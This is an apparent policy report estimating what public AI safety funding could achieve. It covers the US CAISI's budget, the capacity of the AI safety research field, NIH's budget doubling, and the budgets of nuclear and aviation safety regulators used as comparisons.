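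The centre has meanwhile become less stable. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. Their departure would be a large loss for an agency whose appropriation pays for fewer than thirty people. Some observers think being closer to the President could bring the centre more money, while others worry that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

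The administration could expand CAISI without a new law. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account, which was then roughly $1.1 billion, is flexible. Moving $74 million to CAISI would use about a tenth of the flexible part. But the money would come from NIST's other laboratories, and the House's FY2027 bill would already cut laboratory programmes from $844 million to $725 million.

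### What a task list can't show

Even an accurate bottom-up budget can be the wrong size, because it depends on which tasks somebody chose to include. Lieu's bill lists much the same work as IFP does, including testing models, developing standards and working with other countries, yet provides about an eighth of the money. It can do so because it only lists activities that the centre "may" carry out, without specifying how many models to test or how thoroughly. IFP's own two budgets differ by a factor of three depending on such choices.

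The list can also go out of date. IFP criticises the administration's FY2027 request because officials prepared it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a large advance in cyberattack skills. But IFP took its tasks mainly from a plan the administration published in July 2025, before either model existed. By the same reasoning, IFP's list may be too short.

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* again recommends "at least $84 million per year", but now also proposes that CAISI advise senior officials and AI companies directly. A few advisers wouldn't cost much, and "at least" leaves room for them. Still, if the figure stays the same as the job grows, it is only partly an estimate of what the work would cost.

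The more serious problem is that CAISI could complete every task on the list without making anyone much safer. Lieu's bill wouldn't let it regulate companies or require them to share information. If CAISI found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but it couldn't stop the release, so its tests would reduce the risk only if somebody acted on the results. About a fifth of IFP's specialist staff costs are for sharing findings, setting international standards and working with industry, and that money would achieve less if CAISI kept withholding its research.

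Congress could get a more useful estimate by asking what a specific result would cost, such as testing every leading model for agreed dangers before release and reporting within two weeks. CAISI could then work out how many testers it needs from the number of releases and the hours each test takes, and Congress could see which tests a smaller budget would rule out. The estimate still wouldn't show whether the tests were worth their cost, but it would give Obernolte a better basis for choosing between $20 million and $100 million.

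## How much money could the research field use well?

An institute like CAISI would employ only a small part of the AI safety workforce. Most AI safety researchers work at companies, universities and nonprofits, and how much extra money they could use well depends largely on how fast the field can add capable people. If the field keeps growing at its recent rate, it could use roughly $70 million more in 2027 than in 2026. If it grows about twice as fast, it could use $135 million more than in 2026. Both figures cover money from all sources and depend on an uncertain headcount. They could be far too low if AI systems take over much of the research.

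### Counting the researchers

Stephen McAleese, who also compiled the 2023 funding tally, estimated in September 2025 that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. Three years earlier, his estimates were 300 and 100.

To make the count, McAleese searched for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He guessed how many people at each one worked on AI safety. Some of the figures were too high. One version of the technical list included the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre did relevant work.

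The count probably misses more people than it wrongly includes, though. McAleese put OpenAI at 15 technical researchers and Anthropic at 40. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted 373 people working on AI safety at AI companies alone, reportedly including about 200 at OpenAI. Olson didn't define a safety role, so the tally may include policy staff and content moderators.

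Universities are another gap. In 2026, two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 999 papers on AI safety, based on an AI model's classification of titles and abstracts. Of the 954 with full text available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. Many of the other papers' authors probably spend only part of their time on safety, but together they could add hundreds of FTEs.

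No newer headcount seems to cover all of AI safety research, but conference papers suggest that the field is growing quickly. The ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences accepted 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025.

McAleese estimates that the number of technical researchers has grown by 21% a year. This is probably too low, because he assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff, which inflates the totals for earlier years. His counts for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, but the 2025 count covered more organisations.

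### What growth would cost

A simple formula turns the headcount into a budget:

Yearly cost = researchers × (staff cost + computing cost)

If the field kept growing at 21% a year, McAleese's 600 technical researchers would become about 750 by the end of 2026. IFP estimates that a government employee costs $350,000, including overheads. Adding $100,000 for computing, about three times what IFP allows per person, gives $450,000 per researcher and about $338 million for the field. The table shows how these figures would change from there at different growth rates.

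| Growth per year | Researchers added in 2027 | Extra cost in 2027 | Researchers in 2029 | Total cost in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 158 | $71m | 1,329 | $598m |
| 40% | 300 | $135m | 2,058 | $926m |
| 100% | 750 | $338m | 6,000 | $2,700m |

The growth rate in the middle row is roughly how fast some observers think research on making AI more capable has been growing. The last row is mainly a warning about compound growth, since a field that doubled every year would need eight times its present workforce by 2029.

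The result is proportional to the starting headcount, so if the field has 1,500 technical researchers, every figure in the table doubles. Adding policy and governance researchers would raise the figures further, but some of that group do advocacy rather than research.

The cost per researcher is also uncertain and depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has a budget of $47 billion. It spends about 82% of that on work by more than 300,000 people at outside institutions and 11% on work by nearly 6,000 of its own scientists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). That comes to about $130,000 per outside person and $860,000 per in-house scientist. The outside group presumably includes students and part-time staff, while the in-house figure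 also has to cover technicians and laboratories.

University grants for AI safety can look cheap for a similar reason. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is giving four Alignment Project teams $165,000 each for a year, plus computing. If those are Canadian dollars, each team gets about US$120,000. That might pay for one or two junior researchers, but the university probably still pays the professor's salary.

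The number of people needed matters more than the money, even at $450,000 each. IFP's equipped CAISI would need 148 specialists, almost as many as the whole technical field would add in 2027 at 21% growth. CAISI could hire some of them from cybersecurity or biology, but if most came from existing safety teams, the larger budget would mainly move researchers between employers.

### What limits growth

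The field has plenty of beginners. AI safety fellowships, which give newcomers a few months of supervised research, were expected to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even 2,000 graduates would be more than twelve times the 158 new researchers in the table's first row. Some will leave the field and others won't be ready for a full-time post, but there should still be enough graduates for the field to grow much faster.

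Experienced supervisors are much harder to find, and they take years to train. Suppose each supervisor oversees four juniors, one of whom finishes training each year. If a fifth of those who finish become supervisors, the number of supervisors grows by 20% a year. The field can't grow faster than that for long unless supervisors take on more juniors or the field recruits supervisors from elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but they show why money for more fellowships could achieve little if few fellows go on to lead teams.

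Established academics from other fields could help, since they already know how to run a research group. The Alignment Project's first grants included one to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. Academics from other fields may need help with the AI side, so AISI offers grant recipients an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with.

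Better pay would help public bodies compete with AI companies, but it wouldn't necessarily enlarge the field. A researcher who moves from a company's safety team to AISI may do more independent work, but the number of safety researchers stays the same. And if all funders raise their pay at once, they will pay more for the same few senior people.

Computing is easier to expand, because a funder can buy it within months. Access to the most advanced models is harder, since it depends on agreements with developers as well as money. AISI's staff have priority access to leading models, but an outside researcher with a grant may be limited to what a company sells to the public. That is enough for many behavioural tests but not for interpretability, so outside researchers in that area often have to use models whose weights are public.

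The field could also run short of good research questions, although there is little sign of this yet. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were on interpretability and only nine were on control, which tries to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad aims. Control researchers often publish reports and blog posts instead, so nine is a poor measure of their work. Still, another $10 million would probably do more good in a neglected area with clear questions than in one where hundreds of teams already work.

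The field also needs people to choose which projects to fund. Only about 30–60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, mostly at foundations, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Public agencies can borrow reviewers from universities, but people who can judge an alignment proposal well could often be supervising junior researchers instead.

### Grant applications as evidence of demand

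Public grant programmes turn away most applicants. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports the results of the Alignment Project's first round, and its *Strengthening AI resilience* reports those of the Systemic Safety Grants, which fund research on protecting infrastructure and society from AI failures.

| Programme | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Success rate |
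|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | Under 8% |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | Under 7% |

The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports that the fund received over a hundred applications in its first three months. Comparable figures for the US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme don't seem to be public.

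The Alignment Project's unmet demand could be £18 million or £333 million, depending on which rejected applications count. Its 60 grants averaged £450,000 if they used up the whole £27 million. At that average, funding the 740 or so unsuccessful applications would have cost £333 million, while funding only the 41 that were shortlisted and then rejected would have cost £18 million. The Systemic Safety Grants add at most £12 million for their 62 rejected shortlisted projects. Together, the two programmes turned away about £31 million ($41 million) of work that reviewers had thought worth a closer look.

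The smaller estimate is more credible, because most rejected applications are weak evidence of how much money the field could use well. The AI Security Institute's call for applications to *The Alignment Project* welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the subject. That is a sensible way to attract talent from other fields, but it also brings in many proposals that aren't ready. A team can apply to several funders with the same idea, and an AI model can now draft much of the application. On its *Grants* page, the institute asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that wouldn't happen without its money, but applicants have a reason to say that theirs wouldn't.

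Application numbers can even rise because money is short. American medical researchers sent in more proposals after NIH's budget stopped growing, because each proposal was less likely to succeed and they needed to keep their laboratories open.

*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* argues the opposite, treating unfunded applicants as spare research capacity. The number of NIH applicants rose from about 60,000 in the five years ending in 2003 to nearly 90,000 in the five years ending in 2015, while the number who won grants stayed at about 27,500. The argument is fairly strong for medicine, where many of the unsuccessful applicants were probably trained scientists with laboratories, but weaker for AI safety, where a larger share of applicants are new to the subject.

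Funders could get better evidence by recording how many proposals they rejected only for lack of money. They could also check with those applicants a year later to see whether the work went ahead anyway.

### The NIH doubling

Congress nearly doubled NIH's budget in five years, from $13.7 billion in fiscal year 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003, with increases of 14–16% every year. The last part of this growth overlapped with the surge in biodefence spending after the 2001 attacks. Adjusted for rising research costs, the total increase was 66%.

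The money paid for more and larger grants and helped medical schools expand. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that these schools had 48% more faculty with PhDs in 2004 than in 1993, although part of that growth came before the doubling. American universities couldn't train new scientists fast enough. According to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, the rapid rise in postdoctoral researchers came largely from people with foreign PhDs, and permanent faculty posts didn't increase to match.

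It is less clear that the doubling sped up science. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen cite evidence that the number of American biomedical publications rose steadily but didn't accelerate much. Counting papers is a crude test, because a few important discoveries could justify the whole budget and might take decades to reach patients. But if the extra money had made research much more productive, the number of publications would probably have grown at least somewhat faster.

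Then the growth stopped, and by 2007 real spending was about 11% below its 2004 level. NIH cut the number of principal investigators (the scientists who lead research teams) in its own laboratories by 9%. The share of grant applications that succeeded fell from 30–32% during the doubling to an estimated 19% in 2006. The budget has never fully recovered in real terms, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that 2026 funding is still 10.3% below the 2003 peak.

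Young researchers suffered most, and they would have had trouble even if the budget had only stopped growing. A field of 1,000 people that grows by 15% and loses 5% of its people in a year has to hire 200. If growth stops, it needs only about 50, so three quarters of the openings disappear while the students who joined during the boom are still finishing their training.

An AI safety researcher who loses a grant can probably find a well-paid job at an AI company, so a funding crash would harm researchers less than in medicine. But if those jobs are to make AI more capable, a crash would be more worrying than in medicine, because the public would have trained people for safety and lost them to other work.

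Public funding for AI safety is already irregular. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the Alignment Project's first grants, it said the next round would open in the summer. AISI now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A grant that may have no successor is a weak reason for a professor to move a research group into alignment.

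### When AI systems do the research

When AI systems carry out research, headcount is a poorer guide to how much money the field can use. A researcher with a team of AI agents can run many more experiments, and most of the extra cost is for computing. If computing rises from $100,000 to $1 million per researcher, the same 750 people could spend $1.01 billion a year instead of $338 million. Staff costs would then make up 26% of the budget, down from 78%.

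Whether agents could spend more money well depends on the task. They can search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and it is often easy to check whether a prompt worked. It is much harder to check an argument that a model will still behave well when it becomes more capable. If a person needs a week to assess a result that an agent produced in an hour, a larger computing budget will soon produce more results than anyone can assess. The field would then be limited by a shortage of people with good judgement, similar to the shortage of supervisors it already has.

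Automation could make that shortage worse. Employers are already looking for more senior people, partly because AI can do more of a junior researcher's work. That saves money now, but today's juniors would become supervisors in five years. A public funder might reasonably pay for junior posts even when their immediate output doesn't seem to justify the cost.

A funder can cut spending on computing, unlike spending on salaries, without ending anyone's career, so a temporary surge in computing would do less damage than NIH's surge in hiring did. The price of a given amount of AI work may also fall quickly, which is a reason to buy computing as needed instead of committing to years of it in advance.

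### Spending ahead of capacity or growing step by step

Freeman and Van Reenen favour gradual growth because doubling the speed of expansion tends to more than double its costs. Suppose disruption (poor hires, thin supervision, rushed grants) rises with the square of the number of people added in a year. Adding 400 people in one year then causes twice as much disruption as adding 200 in each of two years. Freeman and Van Reenen also suggest that grants include money for a reserve, which universities could use to support researchers when budgets level off.

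Gradual growth is cheaper, but the case for moving faster is that safety research is worth much less if it arrives after companies have released the systems it was meant to make safe. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better. If dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, wasting a third of a $300 million budget might be worth it to get important results two years earlier. Spending can also create capacity, since universities won't hire alignment professors until they expect grants to support them.

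Urgency only justifies spending that produces results sooner. Doubling the number of junior researchers in 2027 might not speed up results if nobody has time to supervise them. Funders could spend ahead of the field's current capacity on things that take the longest to put in place or are easy to reverse, by paying established scientists to switch fields, funding posts for future supervisors and buying computing for projects whose results people can check. Hiring could grow more steadily, at perhaps 40% a year, with grants long enough for people to plan around.

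Funders should also find out whether the extra money is working. In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) argued that any future growth in NIH's budget should come with experiments and evaluation, because the results of the first doubling were mixed. AISI could run such an experiment cheaply by choosing at random among proposals that reviewers rate about equally, then comparing what the funded and unfunded teams achieve. If the funded teams achieve much more, the field can probably use more money. If both groups achieve about the same, the next increase should go to something else, such as computing or access to models.

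## What does nuclear safety cost the public?

The United States spends almost $1 billion a year regulating civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, including about $66 million for research. Nuclear safety is a common benchmark for AI safety budgets, but the comparison depends on which figure people use. The research budget is close to the $84 million that IFP proposed for CAISI, while the total is more than eleven times that proposal.

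Public money for nuclear safety goes to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, inspects them and can shut them down. Companies cover most of its budget through fees, and taxpayers provide the remaining $153 million.

### What each function costs

The American figures below come from budget documents for Congress. The British and international ones are rounded figures for the mid-2020s.

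| Function | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, whole agency | $971m (FY2026) | 2,802 |
| NRC research, included above | $66m (FY2026) | 163 |
| Department of Energy's nuclear office, all purposes | $1.37bn (FY2026 request) | – |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | A little over £100m | About 700 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safety and security | About €40m | – |
| IAEA, safeguards | About €160m | – |

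Research is a small part of what the NRC does. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists about $170 million for inspections and other oversight in FY2026, $168 million for licensing and $309 million for corporate costs such as offices and computers. The research lines in six programmes add up to $66 million, or about $90 million if research carries the same overhead per person as the NRC's other work. The researchers study earthquakes, fires, ageing metal and human error, partly to check what companies tell the regulator. The NRC's request for FY2027 would cut research by 17% and the agency as a whole by 8%.

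The Department of Energy also pays for safety research, but its budget doesn't show how much. Its nuclear office works on several problems, including safety, cost, security and the spread of nuclear weapons (Department of Energy, 2025), and many projects address more than one of them. For example, new fuels that can survive longer without cooling make accidents less dangerous, but they may also let a plant run longer between refuellings. As an illustration, if a tenth of the office's budget counted as safety research, that would be $137 million, twice the NRC's research budget.

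Britain's regulator looks expensive partly because it also oversees Sellafield, a huge site that holds much of the country's nuclear waste. Its budget comes to about £11 million ($15 million) for each of the country's nine operating reactors, but that overstates what it spends on them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards and sends experts to review how countries apply them. It spends about four times as much on safeguards as on this work. Safeguards are inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. They don't make a reactor less likely to melt down, so their cost belongs under weapons security.

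### Securing weapons material

Counting the security of weapons material would raise the American total from about $1 billion to about $3.5 billion. The $2.5 billion or so difference is the nonproliferation budget of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. That budget pays for work such as protecting and disposing of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The United States would need to do this work even if it had no nuclear power stations.

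The best-known programme of this kind is Nunn-Lugar, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress created it in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. It helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the warheads on their territory. In the 1990s it received roughly $300–450 million a year. The NRC's whole budget was then about $500 million, so counting Nunn-Lugar would have raised the cost of "nuclear safety" by well over half. The programme still exists, but most of its money now goes to reducing biological threats.

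Safety and security overlap a little inside the NRC too. Its budget includes at least $14 million for homeland security, and its inspectors stage mock attacks to test the guards at power plants.

### The NRC's budget since 1975

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which Congress came to see as a problem. Adjusted for inflation, the NRC's budget is now about a third smaller than in 1979, although more reactors are operating.

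| Fiscal year | Budget at the time | In 2026 dollars | Staff (FTE) | Operating reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $327m | $1.49bn | – | About 70 |
| 1981 (estimate) | $468m | $1.71bn | – | About 75 |
| 1985 (estimate) | $468m | $1.44bn | – | About 95 |
| 2005 | $669m | $1.13bn | 3,061 | 104 |
| 2014 (request) | $1,055m | $1.48bn | 3,919 | 100 |
| 2026 | $971m | $0.97bn | 2,802 | 95 |

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had $326.6 million in FY1979 and expected $417.4 million for FY1980, an increase of 28%. Inflation of about 13.5% in 1980 accounts for almost half of the increase. The rest is about the size of a $49.2 million supplement that the NRC requested mainly because of the accident. Its original request for FY1980 appears to have been $373.3 million, judging by the cut that a House subcommittee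 recommended. That was only about 14% more than in FY1979, so without the accident the budget would probably have done little more than keep up with inflation.

The surge was short. The NRC expected $468 million for FY1985, almost exactly what it had expected for FY1981, although prices had risen by 18%. In real terms that was slightly less than in 1979, even though about 25 more reactors were operating. In a statement quoted in the NRC's *Project Aim 2020*, Shirley Jackson, who then chaired the agency, told the Senate that the FY1998 budget was the lowest in real terms since the NRC opened and that its research budget had fallen by about 80% in 17 years.

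Research funding has shrunk further since then. The NRC's *Budget Summary* for FY1995 gives $89.3 million for reactor safety research, or about $194 million in 2026 dollars. The two reactor research lines now total $62 million, about two thirds less. The comparison is rough because the NRC has changed how it classifies overheads, but the fall is too large for that change to explain all of it.

The NRC's largest expansion came after 2005, when utilities were planning a wave of new reactors. Its staff grew by 870 between FY2005 and FY2011, while the number of operating reactors didn't change. About half of that growth came in FY2007 and FY2008, when the agency hired mainly to handle applications for new reactors. It also added staff for inspections, licence renewals and security. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that utilities had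 applied to build 28 reactors by 2010, but cheap gas and weak demand for electricity made new reactors uneconomic. Only two of the 28 are running today, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 had little effect on the NRC's budget. For FY2014, the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2013) requested an increase of $16.9 million, less than 2%, and slightly fewer staff than in FY2011. The accident gave the agency a great deal of extra work, which it could probably handle because it had already hired hundreds of people for reactors that utilities were no longer going to build.

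RadWaste Monitor reported that the NRC cut more than 500 positions within four years from 2014, largely because the expected reactors hadn't appeared. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2020) put the reduction in staff since FY2014 at 25%. That left about 2,900 people, compared with the 3,400 the NRC had earlier thought realistic for 2020.

So an accident caused the growth around 1980, and a forecast caused most of the growth after 2005. The number of operating reactors explains very little of either.

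Some published figures make the long decline look much steeper than it was. USAFacts reports that the NRC's spending fell 89% after inflation, from $1.51 billion in 1980 to $169 million in 2025. But the 2025 figure subtracts the fees that companies now pay, and the NRC collected far less in fees in 1980. Before subtracting fees, the agency used $983 million in 2025, a fall of about 35%.

### What the public figure leaves out

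The NRC doesn't build or run reactors, so its budget excludes most of the cost of nuclear safety. Power companies pay for backup pumps, operator training, armed guards and the staff who deal with inspectors. After Fukushima, American companies spent roughly $4 billion on safety improvements, by industry estimates, about four times the NRC's yearly budget.

Companies' yearly safety spending is hard to estimate because much of it also keeps the plant running. Maintaining a pump, for example, prevents both accidents and shutdowns that cost the owner money. If owners spent $20 million a year per reactor on safety measures that a purely profit-seeking company would skip, the total for the 95 reactors would be $1.9 billion, about twice the NRC's budget. The $20 million is an invented figure, but the true one could easily be larger.

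The industry also pays for its own inspectors. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to evaluate plants and spread good practice. Members' dues fund it, probably at around $100 million a year. INPO can't revoke a licence, but its ratings affect what companies pay for insurance.

The NRC's budget also leaves out some state and local spending. Forty states regulate many of the hospitals, factories and laboratories that use radioactive materials within their borders, and local governments have to prepare for evacuations.

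### Cost per reactor and per unit of electricity

The NRC's work on the 95 operating reactors costs $609 million including overheads, or about $6.4 million per reactor. Its whole budget comes to $10.2 million per reactor, but that also covers reviewing new designs and regulating waste and medical materials.

| Spending included | Per operating reactor | Per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Whole NRC | $10.2m | $1.25 |
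| Work on operating reactors, with overheads | $6.4m | $0.78 |
| Research, without overheads | $0.7m | $0.08 |

The last column assumes that American reactors generate 780 million megawatt-hours a year, about their recent output. The average American household uses around 10.5 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If all of that came from nuclear power, the household's share of the NRC's budget would be about $13 a year.

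### Did the money buy safety?

The United States has had no nuclear accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. After that accident, the NRC stationed two resident inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and began collecting operating data systematically. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. American plants also became much more reliable, producing just over 60% of their potential output in the 1980s and more than 90% by 2000, according to Longstreth and colleagues. Strict oversight didn't prevent that improvement, and it may have helped.

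The accident record is weaker evidence than it looks, because serious accidents are so rare. About 100 reactors running for 47 years makes 4,700 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that period would be less than 1%, so the risk was probably lower than 1 in 1,000. But the chance of having none would be 39% if the risk were 1 in 5,000, and 79% if it were 1 in 20,000. The record can't show which of those is closer to the truth, or therefore whether the NRC cut the risk fourfold. It also can't separate the NRC's contribution from INPO's or from the effect of the owners' strong interest in avoiding another accident.

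Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's priorities were a bigger problem than its budget. According to GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors, the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident for some time but hadn't considered most of them important. A presidential commission also criticised the agency for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. A larger budget might have paid for more licensing without fixing these problems.

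Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it costs too much for the risk it removes. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that the NRC's constant orders and reporting rules distracted them from running their plants safely. A 1994 study by the consultants Towers Perrin found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for resisting its requests. Utilities, which had an interest in the result, commissioned the study, but the NRC's own inspector general later confirmed part of the criticism. In 1997, the inspector general also faulted the agency for enforcing every rule so strictly that it drew attention to matters of little importance for safety. The same year, though, GAO criticised the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants.

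President Trump sided with the critics in a May 2025 executive order, accusing the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and ignoring the risks of other energy sources. The second criticism is serious because air pollution from coal plants kills people every year, even without an accident. A rule that makes a reactor slightly safer can therefore cause more deaths if it leads a utility to burn coal instead.

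It is less clear how much nuclear power the country lost because of regulation. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and they eventually cancelled more than 100, including every one ordered after 1973. The Congressional Research Service (2000) lists the cost of complying with regulations among the industry's troubles, along with slow growth in demand, high construction costs, cheap competing fuels and public concern. Poor management also hurt the industry, as at one abandoned project in Washington state where workers reinstalled a section of piping seventeen times.

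The costs that critics complain about are mostly outside the NRC's budget. If a utility has spent $2 billion on an unfinished reactor and pays 8% interest, each year of delay costs $160 million in interest alone, about 16 times the NRC's annual budget per operating reactor. If more staff could shorten the delay, a larger regulator could make nuclear power cheaper. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and inspection work grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

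A smaller budget doesn't have to mean worse oversight, either. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the problems most likely to cause an accident. Two years later, the agency introduced a system that grades problems by their importance to safety. The industry praised it, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had often criticised the industry. How the NRC used its staff seems to have mattered at least as much as their number.

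The dispute now extends to the basic rule for radiation. The NRC requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" because it assumes that even a tiny dose can do harm. Experts disagree about whether very low doses are harmful, and critics think that reducing them further costs more than it is worth. In July 2026, the NRC proposed removing the requirement as part of a much larger rewrite of its rules. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked for the evidence behind the changes and the staff time involved in each one.

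The NRC plans to have 7% fewer staff in FY2027 while it rewrites those rules and prepares for many more licence applications. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, called on the agency to better assess its workforce needs. New procedures and AI tools may let fewer people do the work. If they don't, companies could again wait years for permits, or the remaining staff could approve designs without checking them properly.

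## What does aviation safety cost the public?

The United States spends about $2.2 billion a year on overseeing aviation safety, researching it and investigating accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a budget of $22.6 billion, but it spends most of that on running air traffic control and supporting airports.

American airlines carry almost a billion passengers a year, so the $2.2 billion comes to a little over $2 per passenger. One reason it isn't higher is that manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking of new aircraft.

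### What the FAA's budget pays for

Air traffic control gets $14.4 billion, or 64% of the FY2026 total in the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. That $14.4 billion includes a $4.0 billion account for facilities and equipment. Airports get another 20% of the total. The Aviation Safety office, which writes safety rules, approves aircraft designs, and licenses and inspects airlines, pilots and mechanics, gets 8%.

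| Function | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, whole agency | $22.6bn (FY2026) | 42,892 |
| FAA's Aviation Safety office, included above | $1.80bn (FY2026) | 7,482 |
| FAA's research account, included above | $290m (FY2026) | 174 |
| National Transportation Safety Board, aviation investigations | $40m (FY2026) | 132 |
| NASA's Airspace Operations and Safety Program | $97m (FY2027 request) | – |
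| European Union Aviation Safety Agency | €259m (2026) | 830 |

Air traffic controllers prevent collisions, so leaving out their cost understates what the public pays for safe flights. But they also keep traffic moving, which airlines would need even if nobody regulated safety. Their nearest nuclear equivalents are control room operators at power stations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget doesn't pay for them.

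The FAA's total budget is also a poor guide to trends in safety spending. The agency had $38.3 billion in FY2025, including one-off money for a new air traffic control system and grants from an infrastructure law. Its FY2027 request is $22.4 billion, more than 40% less, but the Aviation Safety office's funding would rise slightly over the same period, from $1.832 billion to $1.836 billion.

The office spends most of its money on staff. It had 7,477 employees in January 2026, according to the FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026), and about 4,700 of them were inspectors or engineers.

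### Research and accident investigation

The FAA's research account covers more than safety. Of the $165 million requested for FY2027, about $75 million is for plainly safety-related subjects, such as fires, icing, ageing aircraft and pilots' mistakes. That is close to the $66 million that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends on research. The safety portion includes $5.5 million for digital systems, part of which pays for research on how to check aircraft software that uses machine learning. The rest of the account goes to work such as weather forecasting, unleaded fuel and fitting drones into the airspace.

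The FY2027 request would cut the account by 43%, but core safety research might lose little. Eight of the safety lines together got $50 million in FY2026 and would get $54 million in FY2027, although Congress had also added $15 million for materials research in FY2026. None of this is settled, since the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November.

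NASA's contribution is harder to isolate because much of its aeronautics budget, $935 million in FY2026 according to OpenOMB's *Aeronautics*, is for faster, quieter or more efficient aircraft. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) puts the FY2027 request at $609.5 million, including $96.8 million for the Airspace Operations and Safety Program, which also works on reducing delays. The $2.2 billion estimate counts all of that programme, so it is slightly too high.

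The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, as well as serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It can recommend changes but can't impose them. Its $40 million for aviation excludes its laboratories, management and computers. Adding a share of those in proportion to aviation's share of investigation spending brings the cost to about $79 million, more than half of the $145 million total in the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The budget allows for 445 staff across all kinds of transport, but departures and a hiring freeze had reduced the number to 416 by September 2025.

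The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a much smaller budget than the FAA's Aviation Safety office, at €259 million (roughly $300 million), but it also does less. EASA approves aircraft designs and drafts common rules, while national authorities license most pilots and inspect most airlines at their own expense. A closer American match is the part of the Aviation Safety office that approves designs and oversees manufacturers, which has $379 million, according to the *FY27 THUD Appropriations Letter* from AIA, an aerospace industry association. About two thirds of EASA's income comes from fees, and it expects to spend less than its full budget because it sets aside €36 million as a reserve.

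### From NACA to the FAA

Public spending on aviation began with research. In 1915, Congress founded the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) with $5,000 a year, about $160,000 in 2026 dollars. By 1958, when it became the core of NASA, NACA had about 8,000 employees and a budget of roughly $100 million, or more than $1.1 billion today. It did important safety work, such as research on keeping ice off wings, but most of its research was meant to improve performance, much of it for military aircraft, so its growth is weak evidence of what a government will pay for safety research.

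Federal regulation of aviation began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required the Commerce Department to license pilots, inspect aircraft, investigate accidents and build airways marked with lights. Aviation companies wanted the law because the public didn't trust flying. At the end of the 1920s, American airlines had about one fatal accident for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's airlines would have thousands of fatal accidents a year.

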